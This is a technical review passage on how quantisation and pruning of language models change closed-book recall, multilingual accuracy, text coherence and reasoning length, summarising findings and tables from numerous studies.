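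Average scores barely changed at 8 bits. At 4 bits, they fell by 1.3 points with AWQ, 1.9 with GPTQ and 2.1 with NF4, but only the NF4 drop was statistically significant. Most of the decline came from biographies with no verifiable claims. Llama-3.1 70B wrote such biographies 29% of the time at full precision, 30% in FP8 and 52% in NF4.

Declining to answer scores the same as getting every claim wrong, although a reader might much prefer no answer. A drop from 71 usable biographies in 100 to 48 would cut the average score by a third, even with no new false claims, if the missing biographies had been as good as the rest. A lower score here can therefore mean that the model has become more reluctant to answer.

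The largest losses, of up to 3.7 points, were for the most famous people, which seems to contradict the finding on rare facts. Mekala and colleagues point out that scores for less famous people were already low and had little room to fall. If a model scores 60 on famous people and 10 on obscure ones, losing 5% of the first score is a drop of 3 points, while losing 20% of the second is a drop of only 2. Sathyanarayanan and Xu avoided this problem by counting only questions that the original model had answered correctly.

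### Why perplexity barely registers rare facts

Perplexity averages over every token in a text, and few tokens depend on a rare fact. If a share f of the tokens do, and compression lowers their log-probability by d on average while leaving the others unchanged, then

new perplexity = old perplexity × exp(f × d)

Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a rare fact, and its probability drops from 0.5 to 0.05. The natural log of its probability falls by 2.3, which, averaged over all the tokens, raises perplexity by 0.23%, from 8 to about 8.02. If the other 999 tokens each became 1% less probable, perplexity would rise by about 1%, or about four times as much. In a closed-book test, every question depends on a fact, so the same drop can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

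Running text also contains clues that a bare question lacks. An article about a novel may name its author several times. A model that can't recall the name can still predict the later mentions by copying an earlier one, and compressed models still copy fairly well from short passages.

A direct comparison by Sathyanarayanan and Xu is stronger evidence that perplexity understates the damage than the percentages in the table above. Those percentages can't prove it on their own, because a 10% rise in perplexity and a 10% fall in accuracy measure different things. The researchers replaced the rounding error in Llama-3.2-3B with random noise of the same overall strength. Perplexity was nearly the same, at 8.84 with the real error and 8.94 with the noise, but of the 777 questions the original model had answered correctly, it got 227 wrong with the real error and 506 wrong with the noise. On Qwen3-1.7B,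 the difference was much smaller, at 211 and 247.

Perplexity is still useful for choosing between settings. Sathyanarayanan and Xu compared 34 pairs of settings, each pair on the same model, and in 33 of them the setting with the larger rise in perplexity lost more closed-book accuracy. They recommend reporting a closed-book score next to perplexity to show how much accuracy the model lost.

Perplexity can understate or exaggerate the harm to a particular ability. In pruning experiments by Jin and colleagues, 40% sparsity raised perplexity by only 2 to 8%, but the models lost more than 5% of their accuracy on closed-book TriviaQA. At 70% sparsity, LLaMA-13B's perplexity tripled from 6.6 to 20.0, but its average accuracy on the overriding test was still within 5% of the original.

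## Is a lost answer erased or only harder to produce?

When a compressed model fails a question that the original answered correctly, compression may have erased the answer, so that the model can't produce it at all. Or the answer may still be fairly probable but now rank below another one. In that case, a better prompt or a different way of picking tokens might bring it back, whereas recovering an erased answer takes retraining or an outside source.

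In *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?*, Hoang, Cho and colleagues (2023) called erased knowledge "forgotten" and knowledge that is only harder to produce "displaced". They compressed Llama-7B and OPT-6.7B with 3-bit GPTQ or 50% SparseGPT, then tried to repair the models in two ways. They either trained a small set of extra weights inside the model, which could put back missing knowledge, or trained only a few vectors placed in front of the question, which left the model's weights unchanged. On the 3-bit Llama, the trained vectors raised the average over nine tasks from 57.6% to 58.8%, while the extra weights raised it to at most 58.1%. On the pruned Llama, each method raised the average by less than half a point.

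These gains are too small to show whether the answers were displaced or erased, though Hoang and colleagues read them as strong support for displacement. They also trained the vectors only for compressed models, and similar vectors might have helped the original models just as much.

### One question in three formats

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *The Benchmark Illusion*. They pruned Qwen3-8B to 50% sparsity with Wanda and compared its answers before and after on TyDiQA, a multilingual set of questions about short passages, using 200 questions in each of nine languages. They asked each question in three ways: open generation with greedy decoding, multiple-choice scoring with four options, and an "options shown" format, in which the prompt listed the four options but the model still had to write its answer. A written answer counted as correct if it contained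 the expected text.

If pruning erases an answer, the model should fail in all three formats, rank the correct answer low among possible next tokens and rarely produce it in repeated attempts. If pruning only makes the answer harder to produce, the model should still pick it from a list of options, rank it near the top or produce it in some attempts.

One question was "When were the Azores discovered?" The original model wrote "Around 1427", and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century", which counted as wrong. But the pruned model still ranked the first token of the correct answer third, and it picked the correct answer in multiple-choice scoring.

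Pruning lowered open-generation accuracy by only 1.1 points in English but by 21.3 in Swahili. Wen and colleagues then looked at questions the original model had answered correctly in both open generation and multiple choice. The pruned model answered 12% of these in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali correctly only in multiple choice. Guessing can't explain this. If pruning had erased the answers, the model would guess right a quarter of the time, so it would get about three questions wrong in both formats for every one it got right only in multiple choice, but it got few wrong in both.

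Raw drops are hard to compare across formats because the starting accuracies differ. Wen and colleagues therefore divided each drop by the accuracy the model could lose in that format. For example, multiple-choice accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.8%, losing 3.2 of the 65 points it could lose before reaching chance, which is a normalised drop of 0.05. The average normalised drop was 0.21 in open generation, 0.10 with options shown and 0.05 in multiple-choice scoring.

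The wrong options might also have been too easy to rule out. To check this, Wen and colleagues replaced them with the answers to other questions that shared the most three-character sequences with the correct answer (1421 and 1427, for example, share "142"). Accuracy was lower with these harder options, but pruning still lowered it only slightly, from 85.0% to 82.1%. The share of answers that survived pruning only as multiple choice hardly changed, from 27.2% with the original options to 26.5% with the harder ones.

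### Looking for the missing answers

When the pruned model could still answer a question only in multiple-choice form, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 3.5 out of 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary. For questions that the original model had already failed, the median rank was 17. Greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked token, so a small shift among the leading tokens is enough to lose the answer.

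Wen and colleagues then drew ten random samples from the models for each of 100 questions per language, and counted a question as recoverable if any sample contained the correct answer. Pruning lowered greedy accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of recoverable questions fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Questions answered correctly only through sampling therefore rose from 10.1% to 18.5% of the total, offsetting 8.4 of the 9.1 points lost in greedy accuracy. Beam search, which follows the five most probable partial answers at once, found the correct answer for 20% of the pruned model's greedy failures, compared with 30% for sampling.

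Adding one solved example in the same language to the prompt also helped. The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points the pruned model's open-generation accuracy was below the original's.

| Language | Survive only as multiple choice | Greedy failures recovered by ten samples | Gap, no example | Gap, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12% | – | – | – |
| Russian | 34% | 44% | 14.0 | 3.5 |
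| Arabic | 35% | 33% | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| Swahili | 39% | 59% | 23.5 | 5.5 |
| Bengali | 50% | 12% | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| Telugu | – | 12% | 5.5 | 1.0 |

The example comes from a different question, so it can't supply the missing answer, but it shows the model what kind of answer to write. Some of the damage may be to the model's ability to choose the right kind of answer. "The 15th century" is a true but less exact answer to the Azores question, and an example with a short, exact answer might have been enough to correct it.

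### Limits of the evidence for demotion

Every prompt in these tests includes the passage that contains the answer, so the results show that a pruned model can often still find an answer it fails to write, but not whether it still stores facts in its weights. The passage also makes the multiple-choice test easier. The wrong options are answers to other questions, so most of them probably don't appear in the passage, and a model could pick the right one just by matching text, even when the options have similar spelling.

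Finding an answer somewhere in ten samples is an upper limit on what a user could get, because the user would still have to know which sample is right. The measure is also insensitive. If each sample is correct with probability p, then

P(at least one of ten is correct) = 1 − (1 − p)^10

If the chance that a single sample is correct, p, falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the chance that at least one of ten independent samples is correct falls only from 99.9% to 89%. A ten-sample score can therefore change little even when individual answers are correct much less often.

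The tests gave conflicting results in Bengali. The model could still give half the answers, but only when the question was multiple choice. Sampling recovered only 12% of the greedy failures, and the example closed a quarter of the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that more of the loss may be erasure in languages like Bengali and Telugu, which are harder to split into tokens. But the low recovery could also come from long token sequences, without any erasure. If the model gets each token right 80% of the time, it completes a three-token answer 51% of the time and a twelve-token answer 7% of the time.

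Even a full-precision model may still hold an answer that it fails to produce when sampled. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports that models sometimes rank a correct answer above all the wrong ones but never produce it in 1,000 samples. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), models such as Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts tested but failed to recall 26 to 34% directly. Wen and colleagues allow for this gap between recognising and producing answers by starting from questions on which the original model could do both.

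Model size also mattered when Wen and colleagues pruned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. In the smaller ones, accuracy fell at least as much on multiple-choice questions as in open generation, which looks more like erasure. Only the 8- and 14-billion-weight models clearly kept their multiple-choice accuracy while losing open answers. This pattern doesn't hold for all models, because Phi-3-mini is smaller than both, and 49.6% of its answers survived only as multiple choice.

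Removing whole layers seems to cause more lasting damage. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, gave models simple sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing a single middle layer from Llama-3.1-8B substantially lowered the probability of the correct token and how often the model ranked that token first. When they removed a quarter of the layers, the model's GSM8K score fell from 79.3% to 0.9%, and retraining all the remaining weights on solutions to similar problems raised it only to 51.5%. A better prompt is unlikely to repair damage that remains after this much training.

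### Writing an answer in the right form

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, compared choosing and writing answers on a larger scale. They damaged eight models with Wanda, SparseGPT, GPTQ and several kinds of random change, and tested them on 16 short-answer tasks. For each task and answer format, they fitted

c = exp(−n × h)

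Here c is the share of the original above-chance accuracy that remains, h is the strength of the damage, and n is the fragility of that task in that format. In compressed models, n was typically 1.4 times as large for writing a bare answer as for choosing one, 2.1 times as large for writing the answer in JSON, a structured data format, and 6.5 times as large for writing it twice with a comma in between. A compressed model that keeps 80% of its above-chance accuracy when choosing an answer would keep about 73% when writing a bare answer, 63% when writing it in JSON and 23% when writing it twice.

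In the last format, 83% of the wrong responses at intermediate damage broke the required pattern. Of those, 79% still contained the correct answer, which a strict test would count as lost.

The difference between choosing an answer and writing a bare one is less certain. When Wang and Bagci removed the correction for guessing from written answers, choosing was more robust than writing in only five of the eight models, fewer than the seven their preregistered prediction required.

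### Larger losses in other languages

The contrast between English and Swahili fits earlier work on pruning. In *M-Wanda*, Choenni and Titov (2025) pruned six models with Wanda and tested them in 15 languages. Perplexity rose substantially between 45% and 50% sparsity, most in languages with little training data. At 50% sparsity, Llama-3 8B did no better on multilingual tasks than the unpruned 3-billion-weight model.

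Choenni and Titov suspect that Wanda's scores favour weights that are useful in all languages. If an input is very active in one language but nearly inactive in the other 14, its average activity is low, and Wanda may remove weights that matter for that language. Their method gives a weight a higher score when the activity of its input differs between languages. Compared with Wanda, it lowered average perplexity by 2 to 7% and raised Llama-3 8B's average score on six tasks from 56.6% to 57.8%, but most of the damage from pruning remained.

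Replacing English calibration text with a balanced mix of languages also helps. When Wen and colleagues did this, accuracy rose on both written and multiple-choice answers, but the gap between the two barely changed. It was 43.8 points with one kind of calibration text and 43.6 with the other.

Pruning does far more damage when the model has no passage to consult, even in English. Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Language-Specific Calibration for Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models*, also used Wanda at 50% sparsity, on an instruction-tuned Llama-3 8B. On closed-book questions, the model's score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 38.3 to 19.4 in English, from 26.8 to 6.3 in German and from 8.9 to 0.2 in Arabic. Calibrating on Arabic text raised the Arabic score to only 0.9.

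These results come from a different model and scoring rule, so they aren't directly comparable with the 1.1-point loss that Wen and colleagues found in English. But they make it risky to assume that answers recalled from the weights survive pruning as well as answers in a passage do. Kurz and colleagues scored only what the model wrote, so their results don't show whether pruning erased the missing answers.

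### Does the same hold for quantised models?

Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that quantisation lowered closed-book scores, but it is also unclear whether those answers were erased. Exact-match scoring marks a response wrong whether the correct answer is now the model's second most likely output or has been lost entirely. Their prompts included five solved examples, so confusion about the form of the answer is a less likely cause of the losses than in the TyDiQA tests.

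The errors that Wang and Bagci observed are also consistent with both explanations. When a damaged model named the wrong capital, that capital was usually more common in training text than the correct one. The model may still store the correct name but now assign a higher probability to the more common one, or it may have produced the common name because the correct one was erased.

The best evidence on quantisation comes from looking inside the model. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested four models compressed with GPTQ on simple facts, such as where a person was born. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B lost 2,116 of the 7,777 facts it had answered correctly, or 27%, and the other three models lost about 12%. For four kinds of fact examined in Llama, the correct answer usually stayed among the model's top five choices at 4 bits, but its rank fell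 to the thousands at 2 bits.

They also applied the model's output matrix to the vectors from earlier layers to see which token was most probable at each layer. For the facts lost at 4 bits, the correct answer still gained probability in the middle and later layers, but less than in the original model, and other tokens then overtook it. At 2 bits, its probability never rose noticeably.

Zhou and colleagues then repaired the 4-bit models in two steps. First they stored the most sensitive weights at higher precision. In Llama this meant keeping the first two layers at 8 bits, which brought back 68% of the lost facts. Next they found the layer with the most confident prediction and amplified its output, which raised the total to 75%. In Qwen3-8B, the first step recovered 40% and the second raised the total to 80%.

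The first step puts back information that rounding had removed, so it can't show that the answers were still there. The second adds no information about the facts, so it is better evidence that the answers had only become harder to produce, especially in Qwen, where it doubled the number recovered. But these percentages cover only facts that the 4-bit models had got wrong, and amplification could also make correct answers wrong.

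The 2-bit results also show that "erased" information can be either gone from the weights or still there but unusable. When Zhou and colleagues rounded only the first two layers of Llama to 2 bits, the model kept 42% of the facts that had survived 4-bit quantisation. The other 30 layers were untouched, so whatever they stored was still in the weights, but the model could no longer use it.

Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, found that the internal activations of 4-bit and 2-bit models still separated true statements from false ones, even when the models were prompted to lie. This shows that some recognition of truth survives quantisation, but they didn't test answers that the models had lost through quantisation.

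*Quantize, Qualify, Rerank* (2026) shows that sampling can help, at least in translation. Its quantised models generated four translations at a low temperature, and a small scoring model picked one without seeing the correct translation. This gave better translations than greedy decoding but took about four times as much computation. An equivalent test for facts would have to draw several closed-book answers from a model before and after quantisation, then check whether software could pick out the right one.

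In one extreme case, quantisation can leave an answer that sampling can produce but greedy decoding cannot. *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs* (Pappalardo, 2026) examines the output matrix, which has one row of weights for each token. If rounding makes two rows identical, their tokens always get the same score. Greedy decoding, which picks the highest-scoring token, can then produce at most one of them, depending on how the software breaks ties, while sampling gives both the same chance.

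With an 8-bit output matrix, Qwen2.5-0.5B lost 550 of its 2,550 Thai tokens in this way, but its score on a multiple-choice reading test in Thai rose from 32.1% to 35.3%. Many of the affected tokens are ones the model hardly learned in training. Several common quantisation tools avoid the problem by keeping the output matrix at higher precision.

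## Do compressed models still write coherent text?

Each token a model generates becomes part of the input for the next, so once a compressed model generates a different token from the original, the two models are continuing different texts. Suppose compression changes the most probable token at 4% of positions. If these changes were independent, a 50-token answer would have a 13% chance of matching the original model's answer exactly, and a 500-token answer would have almost no chance.

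Most of these differences are harmless. For example, "In May she sold 24" and "She sold 24 in May" lead to the same total. A changed token causes problems when it introduces a false statement that later steps rely on, or leads the model into a phrase that it keeps repeating.

### Pruned models that choose well and write badly

He et al. removed eight attention layers or eight MLP layers from Mistral-7B without retraining it. The table shows the scores in per cent. MBPP is a set of short programming tasks.

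| Test | Original | Without 8 attention layers | Without 8 MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.1 |
| Average of five multiple-choice sets | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| GSM8K | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| MBPP | 13.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| NQ-Open | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |
| Average of five written sets | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |

Removing the attention layers slightly raised the model's multiple-choice score but cut its score on written answers by two fifths. Removing the MLP layers lowered the multiple-choice score to 64.3% and left the model hardly able to write a correct answer. Guessing would average 40% on these five multiple-choice sets, so the model without MLP layers lost about a sixth of the original's above-chance score, far less than it lost in writing.

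He and colleagues also give examples of the broken text, using Qwen-2.5-7B's answers to a school maths question about Natalia's clips. The model still gave the right answer, 72, with four attention layers or four MLP layers removed. With eight attention layers removed, it produced a string of digits and symbols. With eight MLP layers removed, it started a sensible sentence and then got stuck repeating "your and your and your and your".

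Removing individual weights similarly lowered some scores much more than others. With half the weights in Qwen-2.5-7B set to zero, scores on the multiple-choice test HellaSwag fell only slightly, while GSM8K scores fell sharply, especially when the zeros had to follow a fixed pattern such as 2:4.

### From small shifts to broken text

He and colleagues explain the collapse by following the effect of pruning through the model:

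1. Removing one layer barely changes the direction of the vector that passes through the model, unless it is the first or last layer.
2. The output matrix turns this vector into logits, which also stay similar to the original's.
3. The softmax function turns modest differences in the logits into large differences in the probabilities.
4. The model picks a different token and reads it back as input. Errors also remain in the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, so each new step starts from a disturbed history.

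For the third step, they derive an approximation:

KL divergence ≈ Var(Δz) / (2T²)

Here Δz is the list of changes in the logits, and T is the temperature. The variance weights each token by its original probability. Adding the same amount to every logit gives a variance of zero and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The approximation holds only for small changes. If the logits of two equally probable tokens move by 1 in opposite directions, it gives 0.50, while the exact value is 0.43. When He and colleagues removed one layer at a time, the formula closely matched the measured divergence in most layers. But the collapse happens with eight layers missing, and the formula doesn't predict how much change a text can take before it becomes incoherent.

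The softmax may also get too much of the blame. Suppose the two leading logits are 20 and 19, and pruning swaps them. The cosine similarity between the old and new logits, the measure used in the paper, is still 0.999 out of a possible 1, because cosine similarity is a poor way to detect a swap between two large numbers. The probabilities go from 73% and 27% to 27% and 73%, and their cosine similarity is only 0.65. The leading token had already changed in the logits, even though the drop in similarity makes the softmax appear to amplify the error. The softmax never changes the order of the tokens, so under greedy decoding it can't turn a right token into a wrong one.

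The fourth step has some direct support. He and his colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-7B without eight attention layers on the clips question and compared it with the original token by token. The two were much more alike at the first token than at later ones. But a large divergence doesn't prove that the text is bad, since two good answers with different wording would also drift apart. When the team compressed the model with AWQ instead, the divergence stayed low at first and jumped mainly after the model had finished answering and carried on writing.

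Their account explains fairly well why multiple-choice scores hold up after pruning. Multiple-choice scoring takes a single step and compares only a few option letters. On the sample questions, these letters mostly had low probabilities, and the same letter often remained the most probable option after pruning.

### Fluent text with wrong sums

Shrestha and colleagues found that pruned models often do badly on their first token, which suggests that most of the damage doesn't come from errors building up during writing. They removed single layers from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and tested each version on GSM8K maths problems, programming tasks and XSUM, which asks for one-sentence summaries of news articles. Removing some layers made little difference, but removing others sharply reduced performance in maths and code. Summaries mostly held up unless the model's text broke down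 in general.

Repetition explained only some of the score losses. Near the sharpest drops in Qwen and Llama, the text was still mostly fluent. In one example, a pruned model set out a problem about chickens and eggs correctly and then wrote that 32 × 6 is 364. Conversely, Mistral without its layer 24 repeated itself far more than before, but its scores held because it gave a valid answer first and rambled afterwards.

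To separate calculation from writing, Shrestha and colleagues ran their first-token test of simple sums on Qwen2.5-7B, then had it write free-form answers to similar sums. They also gave it 200 Python expressions, each missing its last closing bracket. The table shows accuracy in per cent before pruning, after removing seven layers (a quarter of the model), and after retraining.

| Task | Original | Pruned | Retrained |
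|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, first token only | 96 | 37 | 74 |
| Sums, written answer | 80 | 22 | 59 |
| Closing bracket | 85 | 40 | 49.5 |

Pruning lowered accuracy by 59 points on the first token and 58 points on the written answers. The proportional loss was somewhat larger for the written answers (73%, compared with 61%), so writing may add to the damage. But most of the loss appears before the model writes anything. Pruning removed whole layers from these models, which may harm first-token accuracy more than removing only attention layers would.

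The team also used the language model GPT-5.6 Sol to classify 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the original Qwen and 100 from the pruned and retrained one. Reasoning errors were about as common in both, at 67 and 66. Answers with sound reasoning but a wrong calculation rose from 14 to 23. Chance could explain this increase in such small samples, but the increase fits the results on simple sums.

### What retraining restores

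Shrestha and colleagues retrained their pruned models on answers written by the unpruned originals. The table shows the percentage of its original score that each model kept after losing about a quarter of its layers and being retrained on roughly 90,000 answers. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are programming tests.

| Model | Multiple choice | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.3 | 75.8 | 63.4 | 39.0 | 75.4 |
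| Gemma2-2B | 85.9 | 25.9 | 38.9 | 29.8 | 87.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 82.1 | 39.5 | 50.9 | 71.5 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.5 | 32.9 | 28.3 | 39.8 | 86.1 |

Lucky guesses inflate the scores in the multiple-choice column. The original Llama scores 74% on WinoGrande, which has two options per question, so a copy that only guessed would score about 50% and keep 68% of the original's score. Guessing gains almost nothing on the other tests.

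Removing layers can also harm summaries more than the single-layer tests suggest. Mistral lost nearly all its XSUM score. So did Llama when the team removed only its last two layers, though it kept 87% of its GSM8K score after retraining. When the team instead removed two layers that changed the vector least, Llama kept 98% of its XSUM score. The contrast between XSUM and GSM8K may arise because a model that rambles after its answer could fail a test of one-sentence summaries but still pass one scored only on the final number.

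More retraining improved some scores and lowered others. With about ten times as many training answers, Qwen kept 54% of its GSM8K score instead of 33%, but it got worse at MBPP+ and XSUM, and its average over the four written tests rose only from 47% to 48%. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B, a public model made by removing half of Llama's layers and retraining on about 94 billion tokens, still scored only 23.9% on GSM8K after the team trained it further. Its developers reported better results after additional stages of training on maths, code and instructions, so these losses may not be permanent.

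Removing fewer layers lowers scores less but also gives a smaller speedup. With two layers removed, Qwen and Llama usually kept 80 to 90% of their scores on written tasks and ran about 10% faster.

### Pruning models that reason at length

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering, which gives compression errors many more chances to do harm. In *Think Before You Prune*, Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) used SparseGPT to remove half the weights of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model trained on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They compared two kinds of calibration data, ordinary web text and the model's own solutions to problems it found hard. The tests covered school maths (GSM8K), competition problems (MATH-500 and the harder AIME) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

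| Version | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.0 | 92.3 | 43.8 | 40.8 |
| Pruned, web text | 89.4 | 78.3 | 21.7 | 26.6 |
| Pruned, own solutions | 91.1 | 89.9 | 39.2 | 38.8 |

When pruning was calibrated on web text, the model lost 4% of its GSM8K score and half of its AIME score. The pruned models' answers were about as long as the original's on easy problems but longer on hard ones, where the versions that lost the most accuracy tended to give the longest answers. Calibrating on the model's own solutions reduced both the loss of accuracy and the extra length.

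The same method did more damage to a Llama-based model with 8 billion weights. When calibrated on web text, the compressed model scored 14.1% on GPQA, where guessing at random among the four options would give 25%. Many of its answers probably didn't include a valid choice.

Removing whole layers is again worse. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that removing even a few layers can destroy a model's ability to benefit from longer reasoning, while its scores on knowledge tests stay stable. The pruned models got stuck in loops, produced less varied attempts and checked their own work less often. A little fine-tuning did not repair much of this.

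### Conversations and stories after quantisation

Quantisation usually damages writing less than pruning does, because it moves each weight to a nearby value and removes none. Dutta and colleagues tested their quantised chat models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations in which the second request builds on the first. Another language model, GPT-4, scored the answers out of 10.

| Model | 16-bit | GPTQ, 8-bit | LLM.int8() | GPTQ, 4-bit | AWQ, 4-bit | bitsandbytes, 4-bit |
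|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Yi-34B | 7.4 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 7.2 |

GPT-4 gave the two larger models lower marks than their 16-bit originals under every method. Llama-2-70B's mark on the second request fell by as much as 10%. But the marks are noisy. GPTQ with 8-bit weights left almost all of this model's MMLU answers unchanged, yet its mark still fell by 0.2, and the 13-billion-weight model gained 0.3 at 4 bits. All the copies of a model are also compared with the same 16-bit mark, so if GPT-4 happened to mark the original generously, every copy would look worse.

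Dutta and colleagues then read Llama-2-70B's answers themselves and found problems in about 30 of the quantised models' responses. When asked to list only books published after 1980, the 4-bit copy included one from 1954. When asked to begin a story with a given sentence, it left the sentence out. They concluded that the 4-bit copy often ignored instructions and rambled more, with the 8-bit copy falling between it and the original. They describe this reading as subjective, and in one of their ten published examples the 4-bit copy answered correctly while the 8-bit copy answered wrongly.

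On GSM8K, 12 to 30% of the larger models' results flipped between right and wrong under LLM.int8() and 4-bit bitsandbytes. On TriviaQA, where the answer is usually a few words, only 2 to 4% flipped. TriviaQA was also easier for these models, which scored around 80%, so the two benchmarks differ in more than answer length.

Mekala and colleagues had each of their models write 150 short stories that had to satisfy 9, 23 or 39 conditions. GPT-4o judged how coherent the stories were and how many conditions they met. Average coherence across the quantised copies fell by 6.8% for Qwen-2.5 7B and by 2% for the 32B model, but rose by 0.7% for the 72B model. It fell by 4.5% for Llama-3.1 70B and by 10% for the 8B model, excluding the 8B model's FP8 copy, whose coherence fell by only 0.5%.

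FP8 did worst at meeting the conditions, lowering the share met by 1.8 points, compared with 1.0 for NF4. The losses grew with the number of conditions. The 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ copies did marginally better than the originals. Mekala and colleagues call the FP8 result unexpected because FP8 had held up well on their other tasks. FP8 was the only one of the five methods that also rounded activations, which may have mattered, but the study didn't test this.

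### Reasoning at 8, 4 and 3 bits

*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic study of quantised reasoning models, and tested models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Rounding weights and activations to 8 bits, or weights alone to 4, usually lowered scores by about a point or less. The smallest model lost 1.4 points with the better 4-bit method and 10.7 with the better 3-bit one. Losses on AIME were up to four times as large as on GSM8K. Quantisation made answers longer only at very low precision and mostly in small models, although Liu and colleagues had expected it to do so more widely.

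Quantising a model to 8 bits can make its text less repetitive. *Post-Training Quantization of OpenPangu Models for Efficient Deployment on Atlas A2* (2025) found that 8-bit integer quantisation had little effect on the length of programming answers in most setups. In the 1-billion-weight model's slow-thinking mode, it reduced repetitive output by 12.2 percentage points.

*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at what happens below 4 bits. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 and, after the slash, the average reasoning length in thousands of tokens. In the last column, a method called FlatQuant rounds the weights, activations and KV cache to 4 bits.

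| Model | 16-bit | GPTQ, 3-bit | AWQ, 3-bit | FlatQuant, all 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 85.6% / 5.2 | 71.6% / 6.8 | 47.0% / 23.4 | 66.4% / 8.0 |
| Qwen, 7B | 93.2% / 3.9 | 91.0% / 4.8 | 91.2% / 4.8 | 83.6% / 5.4 |
| Llama, 8B | 89.0% / 4.6 | 82.2% / 6.2 | 80.4% / 5.4 | 86.4% / 5.0 |
| Qwen, 14B | 94.6% / 3.7 | 94.4% / 3.6 | 93.0% / 4.3 | 95.0% / 3.7 |

Under 3-bit AWQ, the smallest model wrote 4.5 times as much and got far fewer problems right. A copy like this can take longer to answer than the original, even if it produces each token faster. Across 28 combinations of model and method, the copies that lost the most accuracy tended to lengthen their reasoning the most. The Llama model was an exception on AIME, where 3-bit AWQ reduced its accuracy from 44.4% to 12.2% but lengthened its reasoning only from 14,500 to 14,800 tokens.

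To see what the extra text contained, Lotfi and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the smallest model's wrong answers on MATH-500. They first adjusted GPT-5's instructions until its labels matched human labels at least 95% of the time. They called an error "overthinking" if the model reached the right solution but did not give it as the final answer. The 16-bit model made 72 errors, 19 of them overthinking, while the 3-bit AWQ copy made 265, 139 of them overthinking. The other errors also more than doubled, from 53 to 126, so the copy had become worse at solving the problems as well as at stopping at a correct answer.

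### Loops and unfinished answers at 2 bits

Some models rarely finish their responses when compressed to 2 bits. Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, compressed Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with GPTQ and let them write up to 32,000 tokens per problem. They distinguished loops that began before the model had found any answer from loops in which it kept checking or restating an answer it had already given. Both kinds became more common at 2 bits, and accuracy fell most on the tests where loops increased most (a correlation of −0.85).

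At 2 bits, Qwen3-32B stayed close to its original accuracy on GSM8K and on school science questions, whereas the smaller Qwen3-8B looped on almost every test and scored only 17.2% on MATH-500. Looping doesn't explain all of the lost accuracy, because Qwen3-32B also did worse on some common-sense questions where it finished its reasoning normally.

The limit on answer length affects what a test can detect. When Alimaskina and colleagues raised the limit on GPQA from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the original Qwen3-32B became more accurate. The 2-bit copy wrote much more, but its accuracy hardly changed. A test that stops at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens therefore understates both the gap in accuracy and the computation needed to run the compressed model.

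Alimaskina and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by adding software that detects and interrupts loops. The software then uses the model's earlier answer if there is one and otherwise passes the problem to the 16-bit model. This raised Qwen3-8B's MATH-500 score from 17.2% to 74.2%, but part of the gain came from problems the 16-bit model solved.

*Beyond 4 bits* (2026) describes a less severe case, a 2-bit version of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its correct answers on 40 MATH-500 problems fell from 27 to 20. Hesitation words such as "wait" and "but" rose from 15.5 to 32.2 per 1,000 tokens, and the share of repeated four-token sequences rose from 39% to 58%.

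### Why low-precision models keep writing

Lotfi and colleagues traced the longer answers to points where the original model had several plausible ways to continue. They ran the 16-bit model and the 3-bit AWQ copy on identical text, so that differences in earlier wording could not affect the comparison. The two models' probabilities differed most where the original spread its probability over many tokens (a rank correlation of 0.92). The tokens the copy chose at the points of greatest difference included "wait", "but" and "alternatively". Mathematical symbols and formatting hardly changed. The middle of an equation often allows only one sensible next token, while at the end of a step the model could finish, check its work or try another method. Rounding errors can change that choice, and each unnecessary new attempt brings more such choices.

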